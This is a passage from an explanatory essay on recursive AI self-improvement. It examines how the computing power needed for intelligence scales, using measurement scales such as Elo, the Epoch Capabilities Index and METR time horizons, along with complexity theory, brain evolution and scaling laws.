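- polynomial cost: I = I₀·e^(gt/k), exponential growth

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI* that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. In their estimate, better hardware multiplies it by 1.5 each year, rising investment by 2.5, and better algorithms by 3. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. The next table applies this rate to an AI that starts at level 1.

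| Years | Growth in effective compute | Level if each step costs tenfold | Level if C = I² | Level if C = I³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 4 | 32 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 11 | 100,000 | 2,154 |

Genewein and colleagues think that recent trends could lead to linear growth in capabilities, exponential growth, or something in between. Linear growth could still be fast, though they describe it as slow. If effective compute grew tenfold each year, and each tenfold increase added 50 IQ points to an AI, then an AI that started at the human average of 100 would reach 200 in two years, beyond almost any human score. It would reach 1,000 in 18 years, though such a score may not mean anything. The impact of gaining one level of intelligence a year would depend on what each new level allows an AI to do.

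The line also depends on all three sources of growth. If investment stopped rising and algorithms stopped improving, better hardware alone would take almost six years to provide the tenfold increase needed for one level. Algorithmic progress comes from outside the self-improvement loop only as long as people do the research.

Outside growth and self-improvement can also reinforce each other. Suppose the number of machines doing research grows tenfold a year and each level again takes ten times as much computation as the last. If output per machine is proportional to intelligence, the AI eventually gains about one level a year. If output per machine is 5^I, it gains about 3.3 levels a year, though with a fixed number of machines this second AI would have stalled. A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still make progress several times as fast while the number of machines keeps growing.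 This fits Burtsev's warning that rapid progress is not evidence of self-amplification, since a large outside supply of compute can also produce it.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the path from an AI that automates coding to one that surpasses human experts in every field of science, with growth in both compute and research productivity. Compute quadruples every year, but because of diminishing returns, this would only double the pace of research each year if AI capability stayed fixed. Better AI also makes research ten times as productive over the whole path. The transition takes 18 months, with about 15 spent on the first half of the capability scale and about three on the second. Without the tenfold rise in productivity, it would take about 30 months. The model has no separate term for rising difficulty, so the tenfold figure must already account for any increase in the difficulty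 of each step.

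## Does the answer depend on how intelligence is measured?

In January 2018, the computer scientist Ed Felten used chess to argue that self-improving machines need not cause an intelligence explosion. On the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, he graphed the Elo ratings of chess programs since the 1980s. Elo predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, so a player rated 100 points higher should take about 64 per cent of the game points. Computing power had grown exponentially over those decades and chess algorithms had improved at a similar pace, yet the ratings had risen in almost a straight line, by about 50 points a year.

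Felten then supposed that designing machines is like playing chess. A machine's performance at design would rise only with the logarithm of its intelligence, and intelligence would grow with time T as T log T, barely faster than a straight line. He admitted that nobody knows whether design works this way, but he found it very plausible and thought that people who predict an intelligence explosion had to show otherwise.

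### Elo ratings and playing strength

Ord thinks that claims of this kind rest on an arbitrary choice of scale. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic quantity called Bradley–Terry strength. The odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their strengths, and 400 Elo points correspond to a tenfold difference in strength. A program that gains 50 points a year therefore becomes about a third stronger each year, doubling its strength every 2.4 years. The same progress is linear in Elo and exponential in strength, and Ord finds it unclear which description is better.

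The scale also changes how the compute requirement grows. Felten put the growth of computing power at 60 per cent a year. If algorithms improved just as fast, effective compute grew about 2.6-fold a year. A gain of 400 Elo points took eight years, so it would have needed about 1,800 times as much effective compute. Each further 400 points multiplies the requirement by the same factor, so the requirement is exponential in Elo. Measured in strength, the same figures give a polynomial curve with an exponent k of about 3.3, so each doubling of strength takes almost ten times as much effective compute.

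Felten's readers raised the same objection, and he answered it in a follow-up post, *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). He agreed that an exponentiated rating, which he called "ExpElo", would predict results equally well, and that any measure that grows linearly can be turned into one that grows exponentially. But he considered Elo the natural measure because chess officials had adopted it long before the debate about AI, and because the U.S. Chess Federation sorts players into classes that are each 200 points wide. This is a good reason to use Elo for ranking people, but an argument about self-improvement depends on how much an extra point would help a machine design its successor. Chess ratings cannot show that, since playing chess well does not help a program write a better one.

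Felten also expected progress in chess to level off on any scale, because no program can do better than perfect play. Suppose a program errs on one move in a hundred and makes fifty moves a game. It plays about half its games without error, so it scores at least 25 per cent against a perfect opponent, and its Elo rating is at most 200 points lower. Felten cited an estimate that a perfect player would be rated 3,600, when the best programs were rated about 3,400 to 3,500. Switching from Elo to strength can't remove this ceiling, because a finite rating always corresponds to a finite strength. But the ceiling is a limit of chess, and is little evidence of how far machine design can improve.

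### Both cost models in terms of compute

The same conversion works for any measure of intelligence. If J = e^I, the exponential cost curve C = e^(cI) becomes the polynomial curve C = J^c. Research output has to be converted too. Output proportional to I becomes proportional to log J, and output of e^(bI) becomes J^b. Combining the cost curve from one scale with the output curve from the other gives the wrong answer.

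If we express everything in terms of compute, we don't need to choose a scale for intelligence. Let C be the effective compute the AI has reached, with the machines fixed. Research output is then the rate at which C grows.

- If C = I^k and output is I^m, then I = C^(1/k), and output is C^(m/k).
- If C = e^(cI) and output is e^(bI), then e^I = C^(1/c), and output is C^(b/c).

Apart from constants, both models have become the same equation:

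dC/dt = C^ρ

Here ρ is m/k in the polynomial model and b/c in the exponential one. The growth rate of C is C^(ρ−1), so it rises if ρ is above 1, stays constant if ρ is 1 and falls if ρ is below 1. For example, ρ is 1.3 in the earlier case of tenfold cost and twentyfold output per level, and also if cost is I² and output is I^2.6. An observer who saw only the growth of effective compute could not tell these two cases apart.

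The table shows all four combinations of cost and output, with growth measured in effective compute.

| | Output I^m | Output e^(bI) |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost I^k** | ρ = m/k: stall below 1, exponential at 1, singular above 1 | Always singular in the end |
| **Cost e^(cI)** | Always a stall in the end | ρ = b/c: stall below 1, exponential at 1, singular above 1 |

If cost grows exponentially with intelligence and output grows only as a power of it, output grows more slowly than any positive power of C, however large m is. If instead cost is polynomial in intelligence and output is exponential, output grows faster than any power of C, however large k is.

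Felten's equation belongs in the bottom left cell. What he calls intelligence is C, and a machine's output as a designer is the logarithm of C. On his scale, intelligence grows slightly faster than a straight line. On a scale where each step multiplies the compute needed, the same process grows as the logarithm of time. This matches the stall that occurs when the compute needed rises exponentially with intelligence and output is proportional to intelligence.

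The long run can look very different from the beginning. Suppose each level costs ten times as much as the last and output is I^10. Between levels 1 and 4, the speed at which the AI gains levels rises about a thousandfold, which would look like an explosion. By level 20, that speed has dropped to about a millionth of its starting value. The reverse can happen if cost is I³ and output is 1.1^I. Starting from level 1, the growth rate falls for about 4,000 units of time, until the AI is around level 31. It then rises, and growth becomes infinite about 6,900 units after the start.

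Ord concludes that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. He still counts an elasticity above one as some evidence for an explosion, and would also check whether the elasticity is changing.

Altman's statement that intelligence is roughly the logarithm of resources therefore only places AI in the bottom row of the table, and Naam's N² only places it in the top row. Each row contains a stall, exponential growth and singular growth. To work out which of these will happen, we need to know research output on the same scale, even if we already know that the resources needed grow exponentially.

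### What a change of scale can and cannot alter

Some conclusions stay the same when the scale changes. Ord calls two measures "similar" if, whenever one grows without bound, the other does too. A quantity and its logarithm are similar in this sense, so if either becomes infinite at a certain date (a singularity), the other does too at the same date.

Whether growth is faster than exponential depends on the scale. If A grows at a rate proportional to A log A, it grows faster than exponentially, but its logarithm only grows exponentially. Ord gives the example of a measure whose monthly growth rate is 10 per cent, then 20, then 30. If this pattern continues, the measure grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. Its logarithm is 0.05t², which grows by 21 per cent between months 10 and 11 but only by about 10 per cent between months 20 and 21. A researcher using the original measure could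 therefore correctly report that the growth rate is rising, while another using its logarithm could correctly report that it is falling.

The borderline case in the bottom right cell is ambiguous in the same way. Effective compute grows exponentially while I rises in a straight line, so the growth rate of I falls towards zero. This is a stall if progress is measured by I, but steady exponential growth if it is measured by effective compute. For ρ above 1, growth is singular on both measures, meaning that each reaches infinity in a finite time.

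Ord's result doesn't apply to measures that are not similar, such as a system's mean time between failures (the average time it works before making a mistake) and its share of correct answers. Suppose each task takes an hour, and a system goes from making one mistake in 10 tasks to one in 100, then one in 1,000. Its mean time between failures rises from 10 hours to 100 and then 1,000, while its share of correct answers rises from 90 per cent to 99 and then 99.9. If the system stops making mistakes altogether at some date, its mean time between failures becomes infinite without anything physically impossible happening, and its share of correct answers reaches only 100 per cent.

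Ord compares this with the history of black holes. The first mathematical description, in 1916, contained a singularity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to show that it came only from the choice of coordinates. An infinite value in a measure of AI may likewise come only from the choice of measure.

The same improvement can look small or large even on a measure with an obvious meaning. When a reader objected that chess results only rank the players, Felten replied that other tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the error rate in image recognition. But cutting the error rate from two per cent to one raises accuracy by one percentage point and also doubles the mean time between failures.

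### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The two best-known scales of general AI progress, the ECI and the time horizon, are related in much the same way as Elo and playing strength. The ECI combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It uses a method from educational testing that makes it possible to compare students who sat different exams. In the formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model with capability E has the following expected score on a benchmark of difficulty D:

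score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(E − D)))

A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the benchmark should score 50 per cent. The slope, α, determines how quickly scores rise around that point. The benchmarks ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same difficulty, 145.4, but raising a score from 20 to 80 per cent takes about 13 points of capability on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores, without data on compute or release dates. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

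Gregory Lewis points out in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026) that this is almost the Elo formula, with a benchmark as the opponent. On any one benchmark, each additional ECI point multiplies the ratio of successes to failures by a fixed factor. Ten points multiply it by about eight on ARC-AGI and by just over two on WeirdML. The ECI is therefore a logarithmic scale, and e^ECI corresponds to playing strength.

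*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* measures capability as e^ECI, which suits a model built from elasticities. The ECI has risen roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, so e^ECI is roughly a power of compute, and its elasticity with respect to compute is nearly constant at about 6.5.

The size of an ECI unit is arbitrary, so ratios of e^ECI mean nothing by themselves. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are 20 points apart on ECI, which would make GPT-5 about 485 million times as capable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method, places them less than one unit apart, and the same calculation then makes GPT-5 only about twice as capable.

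*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that the condition for self-sustaining acceleration does not depend on that choice. If capability were e^(ECI/10) instead, its elasticity with respect to compute would fall from 6.5 to 0.65. But a one per cent rise in capability would then correspond to ten times as many ECI points and raise research effort by ten times as much. The condition depends only on the product of the two elasticities, which stays the same. The model belongs in the bottom right cell of the table.

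It is harder to say whether equal steps on the ECI are equal gains in intelligence. Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls the scale linear, in the sense that a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but adds that other things people care about need not change linearly with it. Lewis doubts that the scale is linear even in this sense, because the size of each step depends on the S-shaped curve in the formula. That curve is a convention, and other curves could fit the scores about as well while spacing the models differently. Lewis expects the choice of curve to affect the details but not the overall trend.

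Changes in the benchmarks may matter more, because people design new tests to distinguish between current models. The ECI started to rise faster around 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared along with many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and other reasoning. Lewis finds that benchmarks released since then have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average, so part of the acceleration may come from testing what the new models were good at. Lewis says the evidence for this is far from conclusive.

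A single score also hides differences between skills. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images. A model's skill at AI research could likewise be higher or lower than its overall score suggests, and a self-improvement loop depends much more on that skill than on overall capability.

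### The time horizon

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, created the time horizon to express AI capability in units that people understand. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians, describe its construction in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR assembled 228 software tasks and timed skilled engineers on them, typically with about four attempts per task. The geometric mean of the successful attempts is the task's human time, although for 29 per cent of the tasks METR had to rely on an expert's figure. Each AI then attempts the tasks, usually several times. The basic statistical model assumes that its odds of success fall steadily as the human time, t, gets longer:

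log(odds of success) = α − β·log₂(t)

The time horizon is 2^(α/β), the value of t at which the AI is equally likely to succeed or fail. GPT-4's is about four minutes. The calculation does not use the time the AI itself takes.

The time horizon is therefore the exponential of an ability score, just as playing strength is the exponential of an Elo rating. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that an exponential function of its own capability score, the forerunner of the ECI, predicts time horizons fairly well, explaining 85 per cent of the variation in their logarithms. So when the ECI rises in a straight line, time horizons grow exponentially. Lewis calls the two graphs essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis, even though one suggests steady improvement and the other rapid acceleration.

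Treating time horizon as a direct measure of capability leads to odd conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, has a time horizon of 719 minutes. If each additional minute represented the same gain in capability, this one update would be a larger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined.

Lewis suspects that the exponential curve reflects how people work more than how AI improves. The time people need may grow exponentially as tasks get harder, so a steady rise in AI's ability would produce an exponential rise in time horizons. METR's own engineers completed some tasks from their daily work about ten times as fast as the outside engineers METR had hired, and few people would call them ten times as able. But employers pay for work by the hour, so an AI that can do tasks twice as long may be worth about twice as much. AI's ability could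 therefore rise steadily while its economic value rises exponentially.

Taking the logarithm of the time horizon does not produce equal steps either. Nguyen and Fithian let a task's difficulty for AI vary more freely with the time the task takes a human, and their model predicted success on unseen tasks better than METR's approach. They found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. A rise in the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They also warn that longer tasks, if METR could create them, might reveal new ranges where difficulty hardly changes or rises steeply.

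Nguyen and Fithian estimated each AI's ability directly, without converting it into time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published time horizons almost perfectly. Nguyen and Fithian's own improved time horizons matched METR's less well. METR's graph may therefore be a better record of ability than of the length of the tasks an AI can do.

Ord compares the time horizon to a mean time between failures. The horizon could become infinite if an AI performed perfectly on the kind of task being tested, however long the task was. Such an AI might still be unable to learn on the job or have original ideas, and another AI might solve much harder problems with far less compute. An infinite time horizon would not imply infinite intelligence, so singular growth in the time horizon would be weak evidence of an intelligence explosion.

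The ECI has a similar weakness. Its formula gives a benchmark score of exactly 100 per cent only at infinite capability, so a model that answered every question correctly would have no finite ECI. Epoch AI avoids this by treating perfect scores as 99.9 per cent and by including only models with at least four scores between 10 and 90 per cent. The index will stay useful only as long as there are benchmarks that the best models have not mastered.

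### Measuring efficiency instead of intelligence

Several recent models of self-improvement avoid these difficulties by tracking algorithmic efficiency instead of intelligence. Ord describes one by Tom Davidson and colleagues in which AI already does research as well as people, and further progress reduces the compute needed to run it. The amount of AI labour is then compute multiplied by efficiency. Efficiency has a natural unit in this model, which intelligence lacks, because doubling efficiency adds as much labour as doubling the number of chips.

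In such a model, ρ depends on two features of research. If researchers duplicate some of each other's work, the growth rate of efficiency rises only as a power λ of their number, where λ is at most one. If ideas get harder to find, the growth rate falls as a power β of the efficiency already reached. Since the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to efficiency, ρ equals 1 + λ − β, and the growth rate rises over time if λ is larger than β. This calculation doesn't require deciding whether one AI is twice as intelligent as another, or whether the computing power needed for intelligence grows polynomially or exponentially.

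Ord notes that this omits intelligence. He calls the result an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a "labour explosion", and regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent and would presumably do so whenever that sped up progress.

Even unlimited effective compute might not make an AI good at everything. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and Ord thinks that performance may level off where no such check exists. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* makes a related distinction between the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms and the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. If each gain in efficiency improved the broad capabilities less than the last, efficiency and the narrow capabilities could accelerate together while the broad ones did not.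 A model of efficiency can therefore show whether self-improvement speeds up, but predicting what the resulting AI could do also requires knowing how much effective compute each level of each capability needs.

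## Do complexity theory or biology show that more intelligence must cost exponentially more?

Computational complexity theory studies how fast the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. For many important problems, every known method takes exponentially longer as the problem gets bigger, and some writers conclude that the same growth must limit gains in intelligence. Naam took his N² example from computational chemistry. Computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of trillions since the 1950s, yet chemists still cannot solve the exact equations of quantum mechanics for systems of more than a few electrons. In his second post he added the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities, and thought that raising intelligence could easily be exponentially hard too. *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2025),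 an essay on the blog of the investment firm Pebblebed, extends the idea to every possible mind and argues that hard problems will limit a superintelligence just as they limit people.

### The argument from intractable problems

Gwern filled in the steps that such arguments usually skip. Slightly shortened, they are:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces, such as planning routes, proving theorems or training neural networks, belong to difficult complexity classes.
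2. Such tasks are solvable only when they are small.
3. The best agent therefore solves only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
4. Solving slightly larger ones brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.
6. So even very intelligent AIs would change little.

The difficult classes are mostly those at or above NP. NP contains the problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, meaning in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. A problem is NP-hard if a method that solved it quickly would give a quick method for every problem in NP. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP.

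One NP-hard problem, 3-SAT, involves n yes-or-no choices and a list of rules. Each rule gives an answer for three of the choices and requires at least one of those answers to be used. The task is to find whether any combination satisfies every rule. Trying them all means testing up to 2^n combinations, so a computer that tests a billion a second can handle 46 choices in a day. A computer a thousand times as fast can handle 56, and one a million times as fast can handle 66. For a task that takes N² steps, by contrast, a computer a million times as fast can handle inputs a thousand times as large. If intelligence meant the number of choices a system can handle by trying every combination, each additional unit of intelligence would double the computing power needed.

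These figures are for the worst case, in which a method must always give the right answer, even for the hardest possible list of rules.

### How often the worst case matters

Most real problems are much easier. Gwern cites a planning program that turned a satellite scheduling task into a problem of the same kind, with almost 20 million yes-or-no choices and 70 million rules, and solved it in 14.5 seconds. Testing every combination would have been infeasible, but practical problems have regularities that a good program can exploit. Researchers have also found the shortest possible tour of 85,900 cities.

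Finding a nearly right answer often takes far less computation than finding a perfect one. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest possible. But approximation has limits too. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the conjecture implies that, for a whole range of optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than one standard approximation technique. This result is also about the worst case, so it doesn't make the satellite schedule any harder.

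Protein folding, another of Naam's examples, illustrates the difference. Some versions of the general problem are exponentially hard, yet the program AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of most natural proteins well. It learned from shapes that biologists had already worked out, and natural proteins are probably not worst cases, since evolution favours chains that fold reliably. People can also change a problem to suit the solver. In Gwern's example, a warehouse robot drives worse than a human worker but can follow lines or barcodes on the floor.

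### Limits that people and machines share

If a problem is intractable, it is intractable for humans as well as machines. In a passage that Gwern quotes, Aaronson wrote that P ≠ NP would limit all classical digital computation, and plausibly human brains as well, so we can't infer from it which of the two is more capable. He also wrote that a proof that P = NP wouldn't guarantee a robot uprising. Robots could defeat humanity without solving every NP problem quickly, he argued, because "they'd merely need to be smarter than us" and have better rules of thumb than those that evolution gave people.

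Complexity classes also leave out constant factors, such as hardware speed and code quality, which can easily differ by several orders of magnitude. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, argued that people who work on computationally hard mathematics need never fear running out of work. He called chess and Go the most impressive achievements of AI so far. Gwern points out that both games are hard in the same sense, and that machines had beaten people at them anyway.

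In an older essay, *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson doubted that future AIs would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to dogs, because above a certain threshold every computer can simulate every other one, only more slowly or more quickly. People could follow the AIs in extreme slow motion. Gwern's answer to this kind of reasoning is that an ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years might come to understand human civilisation, but no real ant ever will. On either view, minds differ largely in how much time and memory they need. That makes these requirements more important, but doesn't show how steeply they rise with intelligence.

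Gwern also objects that small advantages can bring large rewards. In 2016 the chess program Komodo had a rating 476 Elo points above Magnus Carlsen's peak. That is enough to win about 94 per cent of games, if none are drawn, and 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. This is a good reply to the claim that AI would change little, but it is less relevant to self-improvement. A small advantage in skill can win a whole match, but an algorithm that is one per cent more efficient saves only one per cent of the computing power.

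Another of his examples applies more directly to research. In a long chain of actions, small improvements in accuracy at each step compound. An AI that gets 99 per cent of steps right completes a hundred-step project without a mistake 37 per cent of the time. If it halves its error rate, it succeeds 61 per cent of the time.

### Where exponential cost remains

Despite these objections, some tasks still need exponentially more computation as they get larger. As far as anyone knows, this is true of solving the worst cases of NP-hard problems exactly. It also seems true of breaking good ciphers, which rest on problems that seem hard for almost every randomly chosen key, so an attacker can't hope for an easy case. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them per second would need about eleven trillion years to try them all. Each additional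 bit doubles the time. *"Intelligence" is not a technical term* uses cryptography as its model for containing AI. But Gwern notes that the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, rarely needs to break ciphers mathematically. It has intercepted computers in the post, tapped cables, stolen keys and exploited software bugs.

Chaotic systems are similarly hard to predict because small errors in them grow exponentially. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, forecasting ten days further ahead with the same accuracy requires initial measurements 32 times as precise. The amount of computation may grow even faster, since halving both the spacing of a three-dimensional grid and the time step takes 16 times as much calculation. More intelligence can't remove this error growth, but it may find ways to make the forecast unnecessary. Gwern quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson's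 paraphrase of John von Neumann, who hoped to control the unstable processes that nobody could predict.

An AI doesn't need to crack encryption keys or make long-range weather forecasts to improve itself. The difficulty of these tasks limits what it could do with its intelligence, but has little bearing on how much computing power that intelligence needs.

### An agent with exponential cost built in

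AIXItl, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised around 2000, does need exponentially more computation to become more intelligent. It considers every program up to l bits long and allows each one t steps of computation to choose an action and estimate the reward it will earn. AIXItl then follows the program with the highest estimate among those for which it has found a proof that they don't overestimate. Within those limits on length and time, it does at least as well as any agent that has such a proof.

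There are about 2^l programs to run, so each decision takes time of order t·2^l. For l = 100, roughly a dozen letters of text, that is about 10^30 programs per decision, and each further bit doubles the number. If l measures intelligence, computing time grows exponentially with intelligence by construction.

But another method may need fewer than the t·2^l steps this one takes. Nearly all of those steps are spent searching for the winning program, which needs only t steps to run. Anyone who already had that program could make the same decision in about 2^l times fewer steps.

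AI developers search differently. They train a neural network by adjusting its weights a little at a time, in whichever direction reduces its errors. A network with a billion 16-bit weights amounts to a program of at least 16 billion bits, so trying every setting of the weights would take 2^(16 billion) runs, but training can produce a useful network of this size with something like 10^20 operations. Training isn't guaranteed to find the best possible network, which is an NP-hard problem in general, but developers have made all their progress so far without that guarantee.

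### Assumed floors and proved ones

Claims about how much computation a problem must take are often assumptions, which researchers adopt because decades of work have found no faster method. Several of these assumptions were disproved in October 2026. Two concerned problems that take only polynomial time. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three of n numbers add up to zero, and all-pairs shortest paths is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two of n places. Simple methods take about n² steps for the first and n³ for the second. The standard hypotheses were that no method could lower either exponent by any fixed amount, and researchers had used them to argue that many other problems were hard.

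In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses with an algorithm that Anthropic's Claude discovered. The exponent falls from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. In *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) then presented a different fast algorithm for 3SUM and refuted the corresponding hypothesis for sums of any fixed odd number of terms.

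For a billion numbers, an exponent of 1.9992 instead of 2 saves less than two per cent of the steps, even if the new method has no overheads. It would halve the steps only for a list whose length is a 377-digit number. An AI that found such an improvement would overturn a central assumption of the field, but would not noticeably reduce the computing power its own research needs.

The assumption about 3-SAT was more directly relevant because it concerned exponential running time. In 1999 Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that for some constant ε no method can solve every 3-SAT problem with n choices in 2^(εn) steps. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it in October 2026. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the paper's algorithm using 14 million output tokens and no human input.

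The cost is still almost exponential. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the exponent as roughly n·log log n/√(log n), which grows only slightly more slowly than n. The paper also shows that many results that depended on the old hypothesis still hold, with slightly weaker numbers, under an assumption from 1990. That assumption allows the exponent to fall below n, but not to n^0.99 or n to any other fixed power below 1.

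The new algorithms have no practical use as they stand. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) improved Anthropic's method and estimated that it would still become faster than the best older algorithms only on problems with about 2^(8.6 billion) choices, a number with some 2.6 billion digits. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination on any input that a computer could hold.

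Proven lower bounds are more secure, but the known ones are much smaller. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^(9/4) steps and that no method can lower the exponent. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the true exponent was 2, which turned out to be too optimistic. Still, the number of steps grows polynomially, and doubling n multiplies it by less than five.

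Another proof from the same week sets a higher lower bound, this time for computing the permanent, a sum of products of a matrix's entries that resembles the determinant but is far harder to compute. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both proved that the number of additions and multiplications needed for an n-by-n matrix grows faster than any fixed power of n. This lower bound is well below exponential, although the best known method takes about 2^n operations.

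None of these theorems is about intelligence. To use one to show that the computing power needed grows exponentially with intelligence, a sceptic would have to show that each gain in intelligence requires exact solutions to ever larger worst-case instances of some hard problem. Nobody has shown this, and the success of approximate methods in AI suggests it is false.

### Brain size and human evolution

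For evidence from biology, Gwern compares how many neurons, the brain's signalling cells, different species have. A fly has about 250,000, a mouse 71 million, a cat 760 million and a human 86 billion. He finds it hard to argue that a mouse is 284 times as smart as a fly, or that a cat is eleven times as good as a mouse at much, so he concludes that additional neurons bring diminishing returns. Yet the hundredfold increase from cats to humans produced a species that went to the moon. These diminishing returns fit a steep polynomial curve as well as an exponential one. Elephants have 267 billion neurons, three times as many as people, so intelligence clearly depends on much more than the number of neurons.

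Yudkowsky used human evolution to argue against models in which every equal gain in intelligence requires exponentially more hardware. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and modern humans evolved from ape-like ancestors over roughly five million years without a hundredfold increase in brain size.

He also argued from the energy the human brain uses, which is about 20 per cent of the body's supply. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19 per cent. If additional thinking were of little use, natural selection would favour using less energy, and the brain would shrink. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, which suggests that better organisation made extra brain tissue more valuable.

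The timing of human evolution also suggests that greater intelligence didn't require exponentially more evolution. By Yudkowsky's figures, it took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, to *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million more to get to modern humans. If each step had needed ten times as much evolution as the last, the second should have taken about 32 million years.

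One reply is that natural selection may have come to favour intelligence much more strongly during the second step, so that more evolution happened in less time. Yudkowsky accepts that this probably happened, but he thinks population genetics limits how much it can explain. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through a population of size N, and takes about 2·ln(N)/s generations to do so. In a population of 500,000, a mutation that raises fitness by three per cent has a six per cent chance of spreading and takes 875 generations, while one that raises it by 0.3 per cent has a 0.6 per cent chance and takes 8,750. So if the benefits of successive mutations had fallen steeply, the evolution of the brain would have almost stopped.

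This reasoning has a gap because s measures reproductive success, not intelligence. If people compete mainly with one another for mates or status, being slightly cleverer than one's rivals may bring many more children. Mutations could then keep spreading even if each added less intelligence than the last. Yudkowsky acknowledges this problem for sexual selection and notes that an AI working on protein folding gets no such disproportionate reward for being only slightly better. He thinks only a strained reading of the fossil record would show diminishing returns, but such competition is an ordinary part of social life.

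A more serious difficulty is that the question concerns how much effective compute intelligence requires, and fossils show only brain size. Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees to better algorithms. If those made each neuron ten times as useful, effective compute rose fortyfold while brain size only quadrupled. We also don't know how many equal steps in intelligence separate the two species. A fortyfold rise is very steep for one step, but over ten steps it means multiplying effective compute by only about 1.4 each time. So the evidence counts against the claim that brains had to grow exponentially even as their design improved, but it can't show whether the effective compute required grows polynomially or exponentially with intelligence.

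Human achievements don't provide the missing scale either. People reached the moon with the help of language, writing and a population far larger than that of chimpanzees, and Yudkowsky warns against crediting all of this to the individual brain. Earth may also be unrepresentative, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to study its history. The path to human intelligence could therefore be much harder than its history here suggests.

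The fossil record also gives no evidence about intelligence above the human level. Brains have not kept growing in recent times, and Neanderthals may have had larger ones than modern people. Difficult births could explain this, but so could falling returns to intelligence or to brain size. Yudkowsky sees no reason why increasing intelligence should become sharply harder just above the human level, and he thinks each improvement should be easier to engineer than to evolve. Engineers can plan a whole design in advance, whereas in evolution every intermediate form must be useful, which is why it has hardly ever produced a freely rotating wheel.

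Human differences are a final reason not to estimate the computing power intelligence needs from brain size. Among people, brain size correlates at only about 0.3 with measured IQ, and childhood nutrition or disease may account for part of that. Von Neumann did far more than twice as much science as an average person of his time, but as far as anyone knows, his brain was less than twice the average size.

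## How much more computing power do better AI models need in practice?

AI developers can measure how much computation each gain in intelligence takes, which fossils don't record. They train models with different amounts of compute and test how well each one performs. When the results follow a simple formula, researchers call that formula a scaling law.

### How researchers fit a scaling law

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of p, the loss for that token is −ln p. Researchers average this loss over text the model did not see in training. An average loss of 3 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^(−3), or about 5 per cent.

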